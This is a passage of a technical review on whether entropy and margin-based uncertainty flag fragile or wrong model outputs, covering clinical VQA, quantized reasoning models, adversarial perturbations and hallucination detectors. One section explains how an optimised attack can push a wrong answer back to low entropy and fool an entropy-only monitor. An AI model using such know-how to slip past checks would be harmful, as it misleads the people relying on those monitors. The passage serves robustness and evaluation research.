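In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (June 2026), Fazla, Testoni and colleagues ran a broader test of clinical visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about medical images. They gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of image, including MRI scans, X-rays and microscope slides. For every question, they sampled ten answers for each of up to four orderings of the options and calculated eight measures of uncertainty.

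They then changed the options in two ways. One version kept the right answer and added "None of the options is correct" as a distractor. The other replaced the right answer with that option, which became the right choice.

Fazla and colleagues tested whether average uncertainty rises when a change to the question lowers accuracy, as it should if uncertainty is to work as a warning. They also tested whether answers that were uncertain on the original question flip more often on the changed one, as they should if uncertainty marks fragile predictions.

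When the right answer was missing from the list, accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points but uncertainty barely changed, so it did not warn of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, for example, fell by 32.7 points, from 42.2% to under 10%. Four of its eight uncertainty measures fell, and the others rose by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the right answer stayed on the list, accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points and calibration changed little.

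The softmax helps explain this failure because it only compares the available options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and two wrong ones 0.08 and 0.02. If the right option is removed and "None" gets almost no probability, the wrong options' probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.20. The entropy increases only from 0.38 to 0.50 nats, and the model is 80% confident in a wrong answer.

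Uncertainty on the original question predicted flips better. The table gives results for the measure that usually worked best, the negative log-probability of the chosen option's letter. The AUROC shows how well this measure separates initially right answers that became wrong from those that stayed right.

| Model | Accuracy change, "None" added | AUROC for flips | Accuracy change, right answer replaced | AUROC for flips |
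|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | −0.8 | 0.872 | −27.0 | 0.770 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −3.4 | 0.856 | −19.3 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −6.8 | 0.798 | −15.6 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −6.5 | 0.773 | −12.3 | 0.626 |
| MedGemma-27B | −2.0 | 0.672 | −27.6 | 0.670 |

Across all 12 models, the median AUROC was about 0.80 when "None" was an extra option and 0.67 when it replaced the right answer. The second test is harder partly because the model has to switch to "None" to stay right, and the original answer's lead over the other options is only indirect evidence that it will. In some models there was also little to predict, because few responses stayed right. For example, only 37 of Molmo-7B's 924 initially right responses were still right after the replacement.

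Wrong answers that later became right also had above-average initial uncertainty, at least when "None" was an extra option. This fits the first premise, that uncertain predictions change more easily in either direction.

Fazla and colleagues nevertheless reject uncertainty as a safeguard. One reason is that it failed to warn when the right answer was missing, which a clinic would not know. Another is that it was least informative where the models were weakest. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, answered 69% of MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty identified errors best on those questions. On endoscopy and microscopic tissue images, it answered only about a third correctly, and nearly every uncertainty measure had an AUROC below 0.60. Many but not all of the models showed this pattern, and each correlation rests on only eight image types. Fazla and colleagues also consider flip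 prediction too weak and inconsistent for decisions about individual answers.

These results are less encouraging than those for the yes-or-no X-ray questions, where a fine-tuned model was right 91% of the time. The models in the broader study were right on 34% to 47% of the original questions. A score that predicts fairly well which of a model's right answers are fragile can still be a poor predictor of which answers are right.

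### Removing the image

A prediction can also be stable because the model ignores part of the input. *PSF-Med* tested this by replacing X-rays with a blank grey image or another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Answers that flip when reworded | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
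| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent under rewording, but its answers also depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent, which flipped most often, did not depend most on the image. The blank-image test does show that a model with a low flip rate can still have a serious fault.

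In *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined how individual tokens depend on the image, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams. For every token in a solution, they measured how closely its internal states resembled those of the image, averaged over all layers. They then ran the same question and solution without the image and recorded how much each token's state changed.

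Tokens with image-like states moved much further than high-entropy tokens. The image-like tokens were mostly words for shapes and positions, while the high-entropy ones often introduced a check, a correction or new analysis. Li and colleagues conclude that entropy mainly reflects uncertainty about language. If so, an entropy score could miss a confident misreading of an angle in a diagram and instead flag a later word such as "therefore".

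The comparison somewhat favours the image-like tokens, because Li and colleagues selected them by their internal states and then measured a change in those same states. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the output instead and found the opposite association in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*. In Qwen3-VL-2B, hiding the image changed the next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.30 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and 0.06 for the 20% with the lowest. Adding noise to the image also had a larger effect at high-entropy tokens.

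The softmax alone could account for this fivefold difference, even if hiding the image changed the logits equally at both groups of tokens. The two results are therefore compatible, since removing the image can shift the internal state most at a confident token and the probabilities most at an uncertain one. Entropy helps predict how far the probabilities will move, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether a token depends on the image.

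*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) examined solutions to 100 questions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In correct solutions, entropy dropped sharply at tokens that relied on the image, but in incorrect solutions it stayed high however much the tokens relied on the image. A token that relies on the image but remains uncertain may therefore be a better warning sign than high entropy alone.

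### Random and worst-case changes

Someone who optimises a change against a model looks for the most damaging direction, which can move the margin much further than random noise of the same length. Suppose an input consists of d numbers, and let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to them. A small change of length r can move the margin by up to r‖g‖, but in a random direction it typically moves it by only about r‖g‖/√d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the worst direction is about 55 times as effective as a typical random one. If random noise usually moves the margin by 0.1 logits, an optimised change of the same length can move it by 5.5, enough to overturn a 0.99/0.01 prediction.

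Researchers worked out much of this on image classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves bounds on the size of random change that flips a decision, in terms of the size of the smallest change that does. The bounds also cover nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a classification survives random noise. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below 1, so a prediction that survives all but one in a billion random changes still counts as vulnerable.

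The gap is even wider for KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst direction is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the input. With ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the KL divergence to second order. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the worst direction must therefore produce at least 3,072/9, or about 341, times the average KL divergence. This gap is a property of the whole network and adds to the worst-case sensitivity of the softmax.

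Wei and colleagues also point out that a change can make the correct class less likely without changing the top-ranked class. Even an optimised disturbance may therefore shift the output distribution without flipping the prediction.

Margins can still help identify inputs that are vulnerable to optimised changes if the margin's gradient, g, has a similar length across inputs. This condition is less strict for random noise. The smallest change that flips a prediction has a length of roughly m/‖g‖, where m is the margin. If ‖g‖ were the same for every input, the margin would rank inputs perfectly by how easy they are to attack. If ‖g‖ varies a lot, a confident prediction can be easier to overturn than an uncertain one.

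*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the logit margin identifies vulnerable images in 32 image classifiers that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist optimised changes to its input. An image counted as vulnerable if changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 could change its predicted class. The margin on the unaltered image identified vulnerable images with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in 30 of the classifiers, but only 0.67 and 0.83 in the other two. For those two, a small network that read the classifier's internal features raised the AUROC to 0.88 and 0.94, so the features contained information about vulnerability that the margin did not reflect well.

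These good results apply to models with some resistance to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues note that every image is vulnerable in an ordinary classifier with no resistance, so no score can separate fragile images from safe ones. Margins became much less useful for the same reason when quantization badly damaged a model.

An attacker has to replace whole tokens in text, but can make finer changes to images given to a vision-language model. He, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that in vision-language models, about a fifth of positions, the high-entropy ones, carried a disproportionate share of adversarial influence (*Few Tokens Matter*, later retitled *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*).

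### Confident errors after an attack

Uncertainty on the clean input may therefore help locate weak points, but a deployed system usually receives only the altered input. This matters little for ordinary rewording, because either wording could serve as the original. It matters more with an attacker, who can also influence the uncertainty score.

The altered images in Ngnawé and colleagues' tests had small margins because they were the nearest images across the decision boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied. A margin threshold would have flagged them, but an attacker can push an input further past the boundary. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. Raising the wrong answer's logit by 4.6 produces a tie, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Raising it by 9.2 instead gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and returns the entropy to its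 original 0.06 nats, so a monitor that uses only entropy cannot distinguish this prediction from the original correct one.

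## Why the most sensitive tokens are often not the most consequential

Most of the evidence so far only counts how many tokens or answers change. It doesn't show which changes do harm. The second premise is that the uncertain tokens, which change most easily, also decide the outcome.

### Uncertain tokens as forks

Wang and colleagues make a strong case for this. They had Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, solve competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672 nats, the threshold they used for calling a token a fork.

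The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose", which connect two steps or introduce an assumption. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The model seems to be uncertain about which step to take next but fairly certain about how to carry it out.

To test whether the uncertain tokens matter, Wang and colleagues sampled them at a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at uncertain tokens than at confident ones, so the model benefits from randomness where it is uncertain. Raising the temperature did much less harm at uncertain tokens than at confident ones, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

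The last result counts against the second premise because it shows how much depends on confident tokens. Doubling the temperature turns a 0.6/0.4 choice into 0.55/0.45, which hardly matters, but it turns 0.999/0.001 into 0.97/0.03, making the wrong token about 30 times as likely. Confident tokens are hard to disturb, but if a model starts getting them wrong, its output soon stops making sense.

Wang and colleagues' other main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the choices that led to correct ones. They updated each model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on every token, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 45.6% to 56.7% and the 14-billion model's from 38.1% to 42.9%. The 8-billion model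 gained less than one point. Training it on the other 80% of tokens instead made it clearly worse.

A token's sensitivity shows how much a model has left to learn there, which is not necessarily how much damage an error would do. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.999, increasing its logit can hardly make the token more likely, so the training signal there is close to zero. For example, a model that already multiplies correctly gains little from more practice, but a wrong product would still ruin its answer.

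### Confident digits in a 4-bit model

In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about quantization. They studied reasoning models converted to 4-bit floating-point formats. In the most aggressive setting, the weights, activations and stored values for earlier tokens all had 4 bits. This lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 56.8% to 50.1% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

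They first sorted 1.5 million of this model's tokens by entropy. The low-entropy tokens were mostly digits and operators, and the high-entropy tokens were mostly connecting phrases, much as Wang and colleagues had found. Quantization flattened the distribution for both kinds of token, which suggested two ways a solution could go wrong. The most likely token could change where the model was already unsure, or the model could occasionally sample a wrong token where it had been confident.

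To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues sorted predictions by entropy into 20 equal groups and compared the 4-bit and 16-bit models in each. In the low-entropy groups, the top token almost never changed, but the total probability of all the other tokens rose by a large proportion, consistent with the earlier calculations for small error probabilities. Over thousands of tokens, even small risks such as these can make at least one wrong choice likely.

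Two experiments tested whether these errors reduced accuracy. In the routing experiment, the 16-bit and 4-bit models processed the same text at every step, and the 16-bit model's entropy determined which one supplied the next token. Tokens with entropy above 0.6 nats, about 25% of the total, counted as uncertain. Lee and colleagues chose a difficult problem that the 16-bit model solved in six of eight attempts and the 4-bit model in only one. Using the 16-bit model for the confident tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using it for the uncertain ones helped relatively little.

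The other experiment added noise to the logits of one model at a time, at either the 25% of tokens with the highest entropy or the 25% with the lowest. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply in every model tested when the noise was at low-entropy tokens, and much less when it was at high-entropy tokens. In the examples Lee and colleagues examined, noise at uncertain tokens changed the wording but often preserved the answer, whereas noise at confident tokens introduced wrong digits or operators that later steps built on.

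### Problems with the noise and routing experiments

The noise was proportional to each logit. With z as the original logit and η as a standard normal random number, the disturbed logit was

z′ = z(1 + ση)

Large logits therefore received more noise than small ones. If confident predictions tend to have larger leading logits, the noise disturbed them more, which would exaggerate their importance.

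The amount of noise also depends on the overall level of the logits, even though adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. With σ = 0.2, the noise on the margin between logits of 30 and 20 has a standard deviation of 7.2 and reverses their ranking about 8% of the time. For the equivalent logits of 10 and 0, the standard deviation is only 2, and the ranking reverses less than once in a million times. Real rounding errors need not behave like this. The numerical noise that Yu and colleagues measured, for example, hardly varied with confidence.

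Noise strong enough to damage the lowest-entropy quarter of tokens must also be much stronger than 4-bit rounding. If these models resemble Qwen3-8B, where half of all tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, the top token in that quarter leads by at least 6.6 logits. Quantization almost never changed the top token where the lead was that large. The noise experiment therefore provides good evidence that changing confident tokens does serious harm, but little information about how often quantization changes them.

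The routing experiment avoids this problem because it uses the errors of a real quantized model. However, the confident group contained about three times as many tokens as the uncertain group, so the 16-bit model made about three times as many choices when it took over the confident group. The noise experiment disturbed equal shares of tokens, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

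The other weakness is the small number of trials. Besides the main example, Lee and colleagues report a geometry problem about the angle bisectors of a trapezoid. The table shows the results of eight attempts with each arrangement.

| Model choosing uncertain tokens | Model choosing confident tokens | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 6 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 4 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 1 |
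| 4-bit | 4-bit | 3 |

Giving the confident tokens to the 16-bit model raised the score from three to four, and giving it the uncertain tokens lowered the score from three to one. The direction agrees with the main example, but a difference as large as four against one would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so these trials cannot show how much of the lost accuracy comes from confident tokens in general.

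*ReQAT* also describes a training method whose objective includes a term that rewards the quantized model for being more certain at tokens where its entropy is already low. In 12 comparisons on the 14-billion-parameter model, adding this term raised AIME accuracy in 10, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. The median gain was about 0.6 percentage points. Rewarding certainty at these tokens seems to help, but the gains are too small to suggest that a lack of certainty there explains most of the accuracy lost to quantization.

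### Do sampling errors explain the loss?

If quantization harms a model mainly by making it sample unlikely tokens, greedy decoding should remove most of the harm. Lee and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at five stages of fine-tuning. Quantization lowered performance by 11.1 to 15.4 percentage points with sampling, and by 7.5 to 15.0 with greedy decoding.

They conclude that sampling errors explain part of the loss. This may overstate the effect of sampling errors, because greedy decoding also lowered the unquantized model's accuracy. Averaged over the five stages, quantization removed 30% of the unquantized model's correct answers with sampling and 28% with greedy decoding, so avoiding sampling errors barely changed the relative loss.

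The sampling settings provide another reason for doubt. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.95. If the top token alone exceeds 95% after the temperature adjustment, the model always chooses it. With two possible tokens, this happens when the top token's original probability is above about 85%, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.42 nats. A digit with a probability of 99% could therefore be sampled wrongly only if quantization had first lowered its probability below about 85%.

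*ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same laboratory, varied the cut-off for five reasoning models in NVFP4, the 4-bit format that some of the decision models used. The models averaged 60.2% on the 120 AIME problems without a cut-off and 59.2% with a cut-off of 0.80, which protects every two-way choice whose leading token has more than about 70% probability. The unquantized models averaged 65.1%. If unlikely tokens at confident positions had caused most of the loss from quantization, the stricter cut-off should have recovered much of it. But that cut-off also removes useful alternatives where several continuations are reasonable, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

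Under greedy decoding, the losses must begin with flips, which are concentrated where margins are low. But a flip between two nearly equal choices can lead to a correct solution as well as an incorrect one, so flips alone do not explain why accuracy falls. The 4-bit model may choose systematically worse approaches at forks, or flips at confident tokens may be rare but harmful enough to lower accuracy over thousands of tokens. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

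### The uncertainty of the surrounding step

A fixed entropy threshold also misclassifies tokens, because a model can be confident about the same kind of token in one part of a solution and uncertain in another. *ReSET* divides each solution into steps at blank lines and averages the entropy within each step. In one solution, step 45 averaged 0.3 nats and step 70 averaged 0.9. The entropy of digits, operators and connecting phrases rose and fell with the entropy of the surrounding step. In a high-entropy step, a digit with only one correct value could therefore exceed the threshold and be misclassified as a fork.

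Quantization raised the entropy of low-entropy tokens, and raised it more in uncertain steps. In those same steps, it lowered the entropy of tokens that had at least 2 nats, concentrating the probability on fewer continuations. Entropy often fell at words such as "Alternatively". A quantized model may therefore be more likely to get a digit wrong and, in the same step, less likely to consider another approach.

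*ReSET* tries to correct both changes. It lowers the temperature at low-entropy tokens and raises it at the others, and in an uncertain step it sets the threshold at the step's average entropy. *ReSET* raised average AIME accuracy from 59.9% to 62.5%, while a fixed threshold reached 60.9%. The gain fits the claim that a token's entropy is more informative when compared with that of its neighbours.

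When the method lowered the temperature at low-entropy tokens to 0.1 and left the others at the usual 0.6, the five models averaged 59.7%, no better than ordinary sampling. When it also raised the temperature at high-entropy tokens to 1.0, the average rose to 61.6%. The differences are small, but they suggest that raising the temperature at uncertain tokens helped at least as much as lowering it at confident ones. *ReSET* still presents sampling errors at digits and operators as a central problem, and cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which lowering the temperature at those tokens did help.

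### Why entropy finds too many forks

Even if every important decision occurred at an uncertain token, most uncertain tokens could still be unimportant. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of a position where the model is uncertain between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but either word continues the same argument.

One study tested Qwen3-8B on a financial task in which the model decides whether two numbers in a company's reports refer to the same fact. To find the forks in a response, the researchers took the five tokens with the highest entropy, replaced each with up to three alternatives, and generated ten continuations from every replacement. A token counted as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer.

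Some of the illustrated forks are choices of fact, such as whether a number belongs to 2023 or 2024. Others are words that nearly amount to the answer, such as "different" or "consistent". After training on written explanations of the task, the model's forks were mostly words about the comparison itself. In versions trained in other ways, the forks included more general connectives, such as "but", "if" and "because".

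This is a better test of consequence than entropy because it continues the text through to the answer. But Pang and colleagues use entropy to choose which five tokens to test. Their method can rule out uncertain tokens that don't affect the answer, but it cannot find a confident token whose replacement would change it. It therefore can't show what share of consequential tokens are uncertain.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) approach the same problem through the meaning of phrases. They collected three- to five-word phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They call the tokens in these phrases planning tokens.

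More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. This is possible because planning tokens are rare. The two figures imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text and are at least about 1.7 times as common among the high-entropy tokens as in the text as a whole.

The 10% is not an estimate of how many uncertain tokens matter. The study did not replace planning tokens to see whether the answers changed. The study also acknowledges that its list of phrases is incomplete, and a token can decide an answer without belonging to a general phrase about strategy. In the steering experiment by Zur and colleagues, for example, the decisive word was "loss".

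The study did find that giving planning tokens extra weight during reinforcement learning usually improved results. With this weighting, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 65.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. The study also describes two overlapping phases of learning. Many models first became reliable at calculation and formatting, and after that most of their progress came from better planning. The most consequential tokens may therefore be digits in a model that often miscalculates, and planning tokens in one that rarely does and fails mainly by choosing a poor approach.

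### Whether an error reaches the answer

The argument that confident tokens are more consequential depends on a wrong digit usually carrying through to later steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. Some corruptions changed a number, such as a 2 to a 7, and others inserted a false claim or a reversed conclusion.

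With Gemma-2-9B, the error spread to the final answer in only 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but in 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure is the least certain, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the corrupted step in 40% of a sample of cases labelled as spreading.

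How often errors spread depended mainly on the difficulty of the task. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of the errors spread. False verbal claims inserted into GSM8K solutions spread only 6.5% of the time. The model usually reached the right answer on easy problems without following the corrupted text, but it depended more on what it had written when the problems were hard.

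AIME problems are hard for the models in *ReQAT*, so wrong digits may well spread often there. But Jia and Mu also found that errors spread less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, than in the two ordinary chat models they tested. The noise experiment may make recovery look harder than it is, because the noise continued throughout the solution and would also affect any attempt to correct a wrong digit. Jia and Mu corrupted only one step and let the model continue without further interference.

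The effect of an error also depends on its position, which entropy at the affected token does not measure. An early mistake can affect more later steps, but it also gives the model more chances to notice it. If the model has a 10% chance of catching a mistake at each later step, a mistake with 20 steps left survives 12% of the time, and one with two steps left survives 81% of the time. A wrong digit in an approach that the model later abandons may have no effect. Jia and Mu corrupted steps a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and the rates above combine all three positions.

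Longer solutions also give errors more chances to occur. When *ReQAT* grouped AIME solutions by length, quantization lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 84.6% for solutions of up to 8,000 tokens, and from 12.9% to 6.3% for those of 24,000 to 32,000. Both groups lost about seven percentage points, but that was a twelfth of the correct answers among the shorter solutions and half among the longer ones. A constant risk of one fatal error in every 40,000 to 100,000 tokens would produce roughly this pattern. The comparison is rough because harder problems have longer solutions and quantization itself changes their length. It also doesn't show whether the fatal errors occurred at confident or uncertain tokens.

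### Token entropy and the variety of solutions

A model's average entropy can also misrepresent how many approaches it might take. The model predicts most tokens with high confidence, so small changes in entropy across those tokens can outweigh, in the average, large changes at the few tokens where it chooses between approaches. In the training runs of *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning*, token entropy often fell while the variety of planning phrases increased. The models were becoming more certain of their calculations while using a wider range of strategies.

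Quantization could produce the opposite combination. Suppose it raises the entropy of 80% of tokens by 0.02 nats each and lowers that of the most uncertain 2% by 0.3 nats each. The average rises by 0.01 nats, even though the model samples from a narrower distribution at the points where solutions diverge. *ReSET* measured changes in these directions in uncertain steps. An engineer who saw only the higher average might conclude that the quantized model was exploring more solutions, when it was exploring fewer and making more errors.

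Raising entropy at every token does not reliably improve accuracy, since extra variety at a token such as a digit produces errors. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that rewarded higher entropy at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reward lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 77.6% to 57.4%, although it raised accuracy by 3.6 points on another competition benchmark.

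### One solution with three kinds of token

A short solution can contain both effects these studies describe. In one problem, a shop raises the price of a 200-dollar coat by 10% and later cuts the new price by 10%. The model writes, "The rise takes the price from 200 to 220. Then the shop takes off 10% of 220, which is 22, so the coat costs 198."

Several words could replace "Then" without changing the calculation. The second "220" determines whether the cut applies to the new price or the original one, and "200" in its place would lead to a final price of 200 dollars. After "220", the only correct value for the 10% cut is "22".

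Suppose a disturbance lowers the logit of each of these tokens by 1 relative to every alternative. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each number as a single token.

| Token | Entropy before (nats) | Chance of sampling another token, before | Chance after | Effect of a different token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then | 1.28 | 60% | 80% | Different wording, same price |
| 220 | 0.61 | 30% | 54% | Wrong price |
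| 22 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.5% | Wrong price, unless the model corrects it |

Under greedy decoding, "Then" becomes "Next", "220" becomes "200", and "22" stays the same. Only the change to "220" does any damage. That token is uncertain, as Wang and colleagues' account of forks would suggest, but "Then" is the most uncertain of the three and changing it is harmless.

With unrestricted sampling, the risk at "22" nearly triples but is still far smaller than the risk at "220". In a long solution with one such fork and 300 such digits, however, the expected number of wrong digits rises from 0.6 to 1.6, and the chance of at least one rises from 45% to 80%. The digits can then do more damage than the fork, which is the pattern *ReQAT* describes. A top-p cut-off of 0.95 would remove the risk at the digits, because each correct digit still has a probability above 99%, but would barely change the risk at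 "220".

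## Confident predictions that break, and tests that find them

The margin usually shows which predictions random noise will flip, but 4-bit rounding still flipped a few decisions that models had made with at least 90% confidence. One way to look for such predictions is to disturb the model, run it again and see how its probabilities change. The second run may reveal nothing new, though. If the disturbance shifted the gap between the top two logits by a random amount with the same spread everywhere, the changes would depend, apart from chance, only on the original probabilities, which are known from the first run. The second run adds information only if the logits behind some confident predictions are unusually unstable, or if the disturbance hardly affects the harmless choices of wording that raise entropy.

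### Adding noise while a model answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, used noise to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. A common method samples several solutions to the same question and calculates the entropy of the final answers. Ten solutions that split evenly between 3 and 4 have higher entropy than ten that all end in 3. Liu and colleagues also added small random numbers to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. They drew new numbers for each solution, so each solution came from a slightly different version of the model.

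On GSM8K, this raised the AUROC for detecting questions that Llama-2-7B-chat got wrong from 0.716 to 0.761. Across five models, the gain on GSM8K ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, the gain was always below 0.02.

Raising the sampling temperature also makes answers more varied, but it helped much less than adding noise. Without noise, raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the Llama model's AUROC on GSM8K only from 0.716 to 0.723, while the best combination of temperature and noise reached 0.790. Noise inside the network therefore seems to reveal something that extra randomness at the output does not.

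The entropy of answers under noise alone correlated at 0.58 with the entropy under sampling alone, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the two capture different kinds of uncertainty. But sampling error must be part of the reason the correlation isn't higher, because ten answers per question give only a rough estimate of either entropy.

### Masking attention heads

Attention layers use several parallel heads to copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Many heads carry overlapping information, so removing a few should not change a well-supported prediction, but it may change one that depends on a particular head. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score called ASMI (Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information).

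The model first writes its answer with greedy decoding. The method then switches off each of the 32 heads in one layer, about 60% of the way through the network, with a probability of 15%, or about five heads on average. The remaining layers recompute the next-token probabilities at every position in the finished answer. The method does this with 40 random masks, so there is less than a 5% chance that one or more heads are never switched off. The layers below the masked one only have to run once.

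If p⁽ˢ⁾ is the prediction under mask s, p̄ is the average prediction and S is the number of masks, the disagreement at a token is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ H(p⁽ˢ⁾)

This is the same mutual information used to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but computed from masked versions of one model instead of separately trained models. Kim and colleagues use it only to measure disagreement and do not claim that it isolates epistemic uncertainty.

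Suppose we ask the model where an object is. Under 36 of the 40 masks it gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.99 and "garden" 0.01, and under the other four it gives the reverse. The average prediction is 0.892 for "bedroom" and 0.108 for "garden", with an entropy of 0.342 nats, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.056 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.286 nats.

Masked versions can also disagree only in wording, such as "sleep" versus "sleeping". To discount this, the method measures the similarity between the candidate tokens' unembedding vectors and averages it over all pairs of masked predictions, which gives an agreement A between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the mutual information by 1 − A. If half of the masks yield a confident "sleep" and half a confident "sleeping", and the two words have a similarity of 0.8, A is about 0.9 and only a tenth of the mutual information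 remains. For two words with a similarity of 0.2, about 40% remains. An answer's score is the average of this adjusted value over its tokens.

As a side effect, the discount brings some ordinary uncertainty back into the score. A also falls when each masked prediction is spread over unrelated words, even if all the predictions are identical, so multiplying by 1 − A gives more weight to disagreement where the model was already unsure.

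### What masking adds to entropy

Kim and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Three sets supplied a text that contained the answer. Two of these, CoQA and SQuAD, used ordinary passages, while BabiQA used short artificial stories about where people and things are. The fourth set, TriviaQA, came without any text.

On CoQA, a token's mutual information and its entropy from a normal pass had a rank correlation of about 0.9, so they mostly ranked tokens in the same order. To see whether the difference mattered, Kim and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's answers at the median probability of the whole answer and at the median ASMI score. On BabiQA, confident answers with high ASMI scores were wrong 31% of the time, compared with 10% for confident answers with low scores. On CoQA, the gap was 12 percentage points.

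The fragile answers in the confident half could simply be the less confident ones, which entropy could also identify. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the part of the score that answer probability and entropy could predict and tested whether the rest still identified errors. On the datasets with a text, the rest had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and dataset. In one of those five, the AUROC was 0.550 with one set of random masks and 0.501 with another. The score adds a little information about errors beyond what answer probability and entropy provide.

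The gain looks larger if a system acts only on confident answers. Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of Qwen3-4B's answers and discarded half of those, either the most fragile or the highest-entropy ones.

| Dataset | Error rate, confident half | After discarding the most fragile | After discarding the highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
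| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Each filter kept 250 answers on BabiQA and 250 on CoQA, so these percentages correspond to 14 errors instead of 23 on BabiQA and 18 instead of 27 on CoQA. A difference of nine errors is small, but ASMI kept its advantage no matter how many confident answers the filter discarded. The same model showed no such gain on SQuAD.

The benefit also disappeared when the system answered more of the questions. Kim and colleagues added the ASMI score to a simple classifier trained on answer probability and entropy. With 70% to 90% of questions answered, the error rate barely changed. They explain that the score adds useful information almost only for confident answers, which a single classifier for all answers cannot exploit. ASMI also did not find a class of errors that entropy always misses. When the two scores flagged the same number of BabiQA answers, each caught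 roughly as many errors that the other missed.

In one BabiQA example, the model confidently gave the wrong answer, "bedroom". Most of its masked versions gave the same answer, but a minority gave the correct one, "garden". This shows that the method can detect information in the network that is not apparent from the normal pass.

### Why the gain vanishes for answers from memory

On TriviaQA, entropy was the better filter. Confident answers with high ASMI scores were wrong 28 percentage points more often than those with low scores, but answer probability and entropy accounted for the whole gap. With those two factored out, the score had AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.511 in the two Qwen models, about the same as guessing.

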